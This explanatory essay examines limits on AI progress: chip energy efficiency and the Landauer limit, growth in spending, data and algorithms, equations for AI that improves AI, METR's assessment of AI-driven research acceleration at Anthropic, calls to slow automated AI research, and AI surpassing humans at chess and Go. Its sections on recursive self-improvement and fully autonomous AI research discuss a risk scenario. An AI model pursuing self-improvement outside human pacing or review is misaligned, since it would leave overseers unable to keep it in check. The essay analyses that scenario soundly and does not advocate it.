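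Lower precision does reduce the energy each operation uses. On Nvidia's chips, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about 4. Everything else then accounts for a 4.5-fold improvement in operations per joule. In theory, lower precision can save much more energy, because the number of logic gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues assume this square relation, which would mean that precision accounts for a factor of 16 and everything else for only about 1.1.

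The true figure is probably between those two. The sources also disagree about whether Rubin's peak speed includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. If it does, all of Rubin's gains are about half as large. Even the higher estimate, 4.5-fold in four years, is only somewhat above the 2.8-fold that the pace since 2000 would give.

Numerical precision can't fall much further. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and halving the number of bits twice more would leave only one bit. Dettmers, who spent years studying low-precision arithmetic, says that manufacturers have already adopted the best formats, and that further changes would improve either memory use or computational efficiency but worsen the other.

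Specialised circuits were the other large source of gains. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, attributes their success to performing more arithmetic for each memory access and using less energy on control. Control, the work of determining which operation comes next, uses most of the energy in an ordinary processor, but in an AI chip thousands of arithmetic units share the same control.

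Ho and colleagues' figures suggest some room for improvement remains. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves such operations, it still uses about ten times as many transistors for them as bare multipliers would. Removing the excess would make the chip less flexible, and a chip built around one kind of model loses its value if researchers switch to another.

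### The cost of moving data

Arithmetic is only part of the work, because the numbers have to get to the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues list typical energy costs in recent chips:

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000–10,000 |

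Reading a 16-bit number from main memory thus takes about 530 times as much energy as using it once. Smaller transistors do little to help, because the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire has hardly changed. This is because the wire's capacitance per unit length stayed about the same in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. As transistors became more efficient, wires came to account for a larger share of the power.

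Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, limits speed in the same way. The H100 version described in *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026) can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. Suppose it holds a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored as one byte each. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes, which takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, and arithmetic units ten times as fast would make no noticeable difference.

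Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user. About 150 simultaneous users would keep this chip's arithmetic units busy. Hennessy notes that doing more work in parallel can hide memory delays but can't overcome a bandwidth limit. A model too large for one chip must also send data between chips, which takes up to 10,000 femtojoules per bit.

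### The energy floor

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Landauer's limit, which physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is

E = kT·ln 2

for each erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is the value of kT without the ln 2, but the slip makes no real difference to their estimate.) At its peak Rubin uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, 14 million times the limit for one bit.

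Silicon chips will not get close to that limit. Ho and colleagues set out to estimate how far the present technology, known as CMOS, can go. They divide the energy of an operation into the part that switches transistors and the part that charges wires:

E = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which charges one wire. C is the capacitance per unit length of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The formula leaves out leakage, which modern transistor designs have made small.

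They took Q to be between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, because a transistor needs at least ten times Landauer's limit to hold its state reliably. They based N on a minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. A tenth of these switch at any moment, so the lowest value of N is 30, but control circuits and other overheads could raise it to 3,000. They allowed V to range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy lost in wires 12-fold. However, some engineers doubt that practical chips can run below 0.5 volts, and at that voltage the loss would only halve.

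Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges and computed the efficiency each time. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times their figure for the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of 5 in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years from 2023. The range from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would take 14 to 27 years. As with the logistic curves, a large uncertainty about the ceiling leads to a modest uncertainty about the date, provided that the pace holds until the ceiling is reached.

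The 200-fold figure depends on how the H100's 16-bit performance is converted to 4 bits. Ho and colleagues multiplied it by 16, using the square relation. With the factor of 4 that chips achieve in practice, the maximum would be more than 800 times the H100's performance. Rubin's peak figure is already for 4-bit arithmetic, so it needs no conversion, and the maximum is about 190 times higher. Real workloads seldom reach peak speed, so they are further from the maximum.

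The estimate also applies only to ordinary digital chips, which lose the energy of every switch as heat and keep memory separate from computation. Reversible circuits would recover much of that energy and could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit because they erase no information. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* describes brain-inspired chips that combine memory with computation and communicate only when something changes. Either approach would start a new trend of improvement with a higher limit, though neither has replaced GPUs for training large models.

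### Dettmers and Fu on the hardware wall

Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that these limits will prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can. He begins by explaining that a processor's larger memories use the same technology as its smaller ones but are slower because data must travel further. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they improve data movement much less. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, but memory could not supply it with data fast enough. Ten exaflops is about 200 times Rubin's announced speed.

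He then lists the features that have raised GPU performance: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers, 8-bit arithmetic and finally 4-bit arithmetic. Each gives a one-time gain, and he sees no important features left to add. Better coordination of the chips in a rack still helps, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

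Finally, Dettmers argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. As long as GPUs improved exponentially, AI developers could get steady progress at roughly steady cost. Without better GPUs, the cost must grow exponentially, which he thinks leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". His conclusion about AGI is also based on robotics, since he includes physical work in the definition and considers data for training robots too expensive to collect.

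A week later, Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu accepts that the constraints are real but argues that developers are far from reaching them. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused capacity. He also points out that models reflect the chips available when they were trained, so the models of 2025 did not yet show what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs could do.

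When the two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, and Fu stressed unused capacity. Their positions are less opposed than their essays' titles suggest, because the bottleneck Dettmers describes is one cause of the low utilisation Fu reports. Software can only partly relieve that bottleneck.

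Fu's gains can also be made only once. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by 5, and 4-bit training might add a factor of 2 to 4. Together AI speaks of the next order of magnitude in performance, but with training compute growing fourfold a year, a tenfold gain would cover only 20 months of growth. Fu shows that Dettmers's deadline of one or two years is probably too early, but not that hardware can improve indefinitely.

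Dettmers's argument is weaker where it moves from the end of GPU improvement to the end of scaling. Rubin's efficiency suggests that GPUs have not quite stopped improving. Even if they had, developers could keep scaling as long as they could pay for more chips, and according to Genewein and colleagues' figures, spending has contributed more to compute growth than better hardware has. Nearly a year after Dettmers wrote, METR's time horizons were still lengthening. But his deadline has not fully passed, and rising costs could still stop this growth later.

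### If chips stopped improving

If chips stopped improving, electricity demand would be affected first. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Training compute that grows fourfold a year increases about 1,000-fold in five years. With no gain in efficiency, a cluster with 1,000 times the compute would need 70 gigawatts, the output of about 70 large nuclear reactors. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of maximum energy efficiency, it would need only 0.35 gigawatts.

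Energy would then also limit how far the price of compute could fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of its purchase price. Even if manufacturers gave the chips away, the total cost of a calculation could fall only 11-fold. Any further fall would require cheaper power or less energy per operation.

Compute could still grow without better chips, but only as fast as companies could build more factories, EUV machines and power stations. On recent figures, growth would slow from about fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year if spending kept rising at its present rate. Researchers could also continue to improve algorithms, which have reduced the compute needed for a given result faster than hardware improvements have reduced the price of compute.

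Better chips alone would not improve pretraining very much either. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's excess loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. If the full 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues consider possible went to pretraining, with electricity use unchanged, it would cut excess loss by a little more than half.

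## How long spending, data and research can keep growing

Better chips contribute less to the growth of AI's effective compute than higher spending or better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these factors give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold because each factor is uncertain and the errors multiply.

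### Removing one factor at a time

The factors multiply, so growth can continue after one of them stops. The table removes them in turn. Its last column assumes that METR's time horizon now doubles every four months and grows as a fixed power of effective compute.

| What stops growing | Effective compute per year | Doubling time of effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
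| Nothing | 11.25 times | 3.4 months | 4.0 months |
| Hardware | 7.5 times | 4.1 months | 4.8 months |
| Spending | 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 6.4 months |
| Algorithms | 3.75 times | 6.3 months | 7.3 months |
| Hardware and spending | 3 times | 7.6 months | 8.8 months |

Growth is still exponential in every row. If chips stopped improving or the investment boom ended, and the other factors continued as before, growth would slow but not stop.

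Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without any growth in spending, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So the most capable systems could stop improving while millions more people gained access to their existing abilities.

The factor for algorithms is the least certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. At the tenfold rate, effective compute would double every 2.3 months.

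### Algorithms that depend on compute

The table assumes that researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly if their stock of chips stopped growing. This is doubtful, because they find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

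Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. New methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from scaling up. Developers would lose that part if their runs stopped growing. If algorithms then improved only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute in the table's last row would double every 20 months instead of every 7.6 months.

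Whitfill and colleagues (2025) go further with a model in which spending on compute also produces the algorithmic progress, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year and the horizon would double every 13 months, compared with every 6.4 months in the table. If hardware also stopped improving, the horizon would stop growing.

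It is hard to tell from the historical record which picture is right, because compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily over the same years. Nobody has seen whether algorithms would keep improving through a long period of flat compute. The table therefore probably shows the mildest version of each slowdown.

### Money and electricity

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company that now spends $10 billion a year on compute would spend nearly $1 trillion a year after five years and about $95 trillion after ten, which is most of the world's current annual economic output.

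How far companies get along this path depends partly on how much their customers spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Revenue growing that fast could pay for rising compute budgets for some time.

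Part of the acceleration comes from faster-growing companies earning a larger share of the total revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue.

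Electricity use rises only a little more slowly than compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips double their energy efficiency every 2.7 years, as they have since 2000, the power needed for the largest run grows about 3.1-fold a year. A developer that starts with a one-gigawatt cluster would need about 30 gigawatts after three years and 280 after five, which is more than half the average output of all power stations in the United States. Developers can reduce the power needed by making a run last longer, but each doubling of its length offsets only about seven months of growth.

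Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his argument that developers could expand RL cheaply only while it was a small part of their budgets. These limits make a slowdown likely within about five years unless revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. The exact year is less certain, because companies can borrow and investors have so far been willing to pay for capacity before customers need it.

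### Training text and its substitutes

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, and projected that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, they need twice as many tokens each year. At that rate, a stock ten times larger would last only 3.3 years longer.

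Since then developers have relied more on data that AI produces. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works in mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model writes a large number of problems and solutions, software discards those that fail a check, and the rest become training data for the next model. Companies also avoid the need for more human text by building virtual environments for RL, where a model can practise a task as often as its developers can afford.

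Both work best where a program can check the result, which isn't possible for much ordinary work. Transformer predicts AI will probably need new approaches before it can learn more from each example. Cunningham and colleagues cite more encouraging research, in which most past algorithmic progress had the same effect as adding data. If that continues, AI will be able to learn more from the same stock of text each year.

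A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to make all abilities level off at once. Skills that can be checked automatically could keep improving while others slow down, and an index built mostly from checkable tasks would not show the difference.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Research also needs people. Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At 2.5-fold a year, a company with 1,000 employees would have nearly 10 million after ten years, so hiring must slow well before then.

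In many fields, keeping up the pace of progress has required ever more researchers. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), found that maintaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding to argue against the idea that AI could improve itself at an ever faster rate. He argues that if people find the easy improvements first, an AI system that takes over the research will face the harder ones, and its improvement should slow.

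Over about four decades, research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, a million-fold increase. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of transistor numbers. If the researchers had been programs on those chips, the improved hardware could have run far more than 18 times as many of them.

The main reply to Thorstad's argument is that a company can't train a million new engineers in a year, but it can run more copies of an AI system, and each gain in efficiency lets it run more copies on the same chips. Growth could therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. But it might not, because chipmakers also needed new factories and much more capital, which extra researchers could not have replaced.

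### The equation for AI that improves AI

Economists have a standard way to describe such feedback. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = k·A^r

where A is the level of AI capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes four months.

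| r | Kind of growth | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 341 years |
| 0.8 | slower than exponential | 16 months |
| 1 | exponential | 4 months |
| 1.2 | hyperbolic | 1 month |
| 2 | hyperbolic | about 3 hours |

If r is greater than 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With r = 1.2, this happens after about 31 months. If r is between 0 and 1, A's percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A still rises without limit. Diminishing returns of this kind can therefore slow growth, but a ceiling would require some limit that the equation leaves out.

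A model by the economist Charles Jones connects r to the difficulty of finding ideas. It gives the speed of progress as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as earlier ones accumulate. If L stays constant, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

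Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour, L, depends on A. In recent models, A is computational efficiency and L equals C·A, where C is the compute available for research. If C is constant, the equation becomes the earlier one with r = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses the same test, whether doubling research effort on the same number of chips would at least double the quality of the algorithms. It says past research gives a good chance that it would, though the ratio could be below one.

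Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But the paper measures effort by the number of human researchers, who had more chips for experiments every year, so some of the progress must be due to the chips.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If algorithms improve threefold a year, staff grows 2.5-fold, the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, and salaries make up a third of the cost of research, then the return to research is 1.2 counting only staff, and 1.0 counting staff and chips in proportion to their cost. With estimates of algorithmic progress between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, the second figure ranges from 0.8 to 2.1, so the evidence does not establish whether the return is above or below 1.

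A return above 1 might still not be enough for growth to accelerate, because more AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. If labour contributed a third of research effort, in line with its share of the cost, doubling labour alone would raise effort by only 26%, and the return would have to exceed 3. AI might need fewer experiments than people do, which would lower that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

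### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's current contribution to AI research would be enough to keep progress accelerating if human labour and compute stopped growing. They calculate that each additional point on the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came into use, the actual figure has been about 9%.

A rough reconstruction shows why the threshold is about that high. The ECI has risen about 14 points a year while effective compute has doubled about 3.5 times a year, so each doubling has come with a gain of about 4 points. If the return to research is 1, research productivity must double over those 4 points to keep the pace from falling, which requires a 19% increase per point. If the return is 1.2, an increase of about 15% per point is enough. At 9% per point, productivity rises by only 41% over 4 points.

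The loop would thus need to be about 1.7 times as strong, though Naam estimates 5 to 10 times. He notes that even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed only 86% without help, and that Anthropic reported no research tasks in its most autonomous category. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise considers self-improvement real but does not expect it to cause a sudden takeoff.

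All three expect today's loop to fall short of a runaway process, but the difference between 1.7 and 5 to 10 greatly affects how long that will last. Cunningham and colleagues base their 9% on engineers' own reports of productivity gains, which may be overestimates. But they say there is ample evidence that the figure has risen recently, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

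METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed evidence from inside a company, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae reports that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the doubling and the 80% figure are both right, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

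Anthropic employees reported a much larger effect, according to The Indian Express. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the company would work twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would work only 2.2 times as fast.

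People who expect AI research to remain slow also point to the work that stays with humans. aisnakeoil, a Substack account critical of AI hype, predicts that AI will take over every task that someone can specify, while people keep the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. If so, automating all those tasks would not cause a sudden jump. This argument assumes that the remaining work will stay difficult for AI, which no measurement has established.

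Critics have also questioned how much of Anthropic's progress is due to AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both claims could be true, because most research compute may go into experiments rather than the training runs METR's statement covers.

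Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI self-improvement is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, to measure whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones in later generations of AI. AI can speed up research considerably even when this number is below 1, but the effect builds on itself only when the number is above 1, and even then the acceleration may not be visible at first.

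### Generation time and the end of acceleration

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, improvement is continuous, and every gain immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

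T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The first condition requires infinitely many generations to fit into a limited time, so the generation time must fall towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the first generation takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If no generation can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth could still be far faster than exponential for a while.

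Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software that manages its tools in seconds, but loops this short improve only a small part of the system and should soon run out of gains. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. AI can probably shorten each loop only so far.

He thinks it plausible that growth would go through several phases. At first, human research produces ordinary exponential growth. AI then shortens each generation, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a higher rate. For example, if each generation doubled capability and the generation time fell from six months to a minimum of one month, capability would then keep doubling every month. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches some ceiling,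 as in a logistic curve.

Early measurements would not show which of these phases lies ahead. Ord shows that data from any limited stretch of a growth curve can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because that depends on the whole curve. A process that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after might seem to be approaching a singularity, but it would never reach one if its growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

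An acceleration can also end early, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, because AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. They give the example of two steps that each use half of the total computing. If AI reduces one step's share to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

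Even a loop that stayed strong would not raise the ceiling of the methods it improves. In the worked example, cutting the doubling time from four months to two would bring the inflection point forward from 26.5 months to about 13, but the time horizon would still level off at its ceiling of 100 hours.

AI research could raise the ceiling on capabilities by finding a different method, as the jet engine did for aircraft. Faster research would find that method sooner but would not change its ceiling. An AI company that made ten years of progress in one year would therefore learn sooner where the limits are, but it would not necessarily end up with more capable systems than a slower company using the same methods.

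### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also slow AI before any technical or economic limit does. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* examined their case and found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but found that how much this would accelerate AI and what risks it would bring are less well understood.

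An AI company can call for a slowdown without slowing its own work, as Anthropic shows. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR was examining Anthropic at the time. The company was also preparing to go public that November.

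METR's results show that Amodei's company was still accelerating, but METR finished collecting data in late October, only about six weeks after his call, which is too early to show whether the call will have an effect. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, which is a reason to expect little from voluntary restraint without an agreement that the rivals will also keep.

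Pressure to act may grow, however. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic, in papers for its share sale, said it might soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a statement quoted by aisnakeoil, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

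The effect of a pause would depend on which input it stopped. If companies halted large training runs for a year but kept buying chips at the usual rate, they could resume with 3.75 times as much compute, which would make up for much of the delay. Limiting the number of chips would have a longer-lasting effect, because it would also restrict the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If governments enforced such a limit for decades, AI capabilities could level off far below what the technology allows, much as crewed aircraft have stayed below the speeds that engineers know how to reach.

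## Tasks on which AI has already passed humans

If the best people were close to the limit of what any system can do, progress on a task should slow as AI reached their level. AI has already reached that level on a few tasks, so researchers can check whether progress slowed. Board games provide the longest records. In persuasion and forecasting, AI caught up with experts only recently, so there is less evidence about progress beyond expert level.

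### Chess ratings since 1957

On chess's Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A beginner at chess is rated around 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014. The engine ratings below come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), except the 1984 rating, which is from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

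| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | just under 3500 |
| 2020 | best engine on the Swedish rating list | 3558 |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, four decades after the first complete chess program. Because one short match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka's rating passed that of every human. By that measure, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

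Progress in chess did not level off at human level. Chess engines gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The first figure is uncertain because AI Impacts found no good source for the 1957 rating. Counting from 1984 instead gives 58 points a year up to 2006, so progress may have slowed slightly after that. By 2020 the best engine was rated 676 points above Carlsen's peak, a gap at which it should score about 98% against him. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster hardware explains 30–50% of the recent progress and better algorithms the rest.

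AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance. The rules must set one, but nobody has calculated it. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, an engine that drew 90 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other 10 would be only 35 rating points below perfection. As engines approach perfect play, they draw more and more of their games with one another, and their ratings have to level off at the limit set by the rules.

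Handicap games also measure chess engines' lead over people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when engines first overtook top humans, a one-pawn handicap was enough to let the humans win. Engines can now give up about 2.4 pawns. They have been somewhat slower to gain the third pawn than the first two, but it is too early to call that a plateau.

### Go

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner to superhuman level, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners, although the early estimates are informed guesses. The final advance was sudden. Programs were still weaker than the best human players in January 2015, but in May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the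 world.

Progress did not stop at the level of the best human. That October, DeepMind presented a version trained only by playing against itself, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months, as much as chess engines gained in nearly eight years after 2006. Games between two versions of one program can exaggerate the difference in strength, and DeepMind ran these games itself.

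### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that AI would cross the range of human intelligence quickly because the range is narrow. On a scale from a mouse through a chimpanzee to people, they place the least and most intelligent humans almost at the same point, since all human brains have much the same size and design. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range, then pass the top almost at once.

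Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, cited games as evidence that AI can take decades to move through the range of human ability. Chess programs spent about four decades improving within that range, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving through it gradually. The clearest cases of AI crossing it quickly were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. Recognising objects in photographs is another narrow problem, and AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

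In chess, about 2,080 Elo points separate a beginner from Magnus Carlsen, three times the lead that the best engine of 2020 had over him. A scale of intelligence from mouse to human doesn't show how wide this human range is, because a mouse can't play chess at all.

Grace also gave reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster. Chess algorithms of the time gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. From the loose correlation between brain size and intelligence, she calculated very roughly that a human brain would gain about 300 points if it doubled in size. Crossing the whole human range in chess would take 7 doublings at 300 points each, but 35 to 69 doublings at 30 to 60 points each. Training compute has recently grown fourfold a year, or two doublings, so 7 doublings would take three and a half years and 35 would take more than 17. Nobody knows which figure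 is closer for language models, and brain size is not equivalent to training compute. Still, the calculation shows that the number of doublings needed to cross the human range depends on the method used.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will be able to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They consider chess an exception because computers beat people at it through speed, and they say most work requires neither long high-speed calculations nor fast reactions. On many other tasks, they argue, the outcome is partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and people's error rates are already close to the minimum possible.

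Forecasting shows how this would work. Researchers grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term comes from the forecaster's mistakes. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and one who is off by 10 percentage points expects 0.22. An AI that removed this error would improve the score by less than 5%.

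The weak point in this argument is that p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read more documents may see that an event that seemed 70% likely is nearly certain, which removes most of the "unavoidable" error. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply posted on LessWrong, similarly objects that people can't judge how random the world is from their own limited understanding of it.

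Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions are compatible with continued progress. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that the world they describe includes AI far more advanced than today's.

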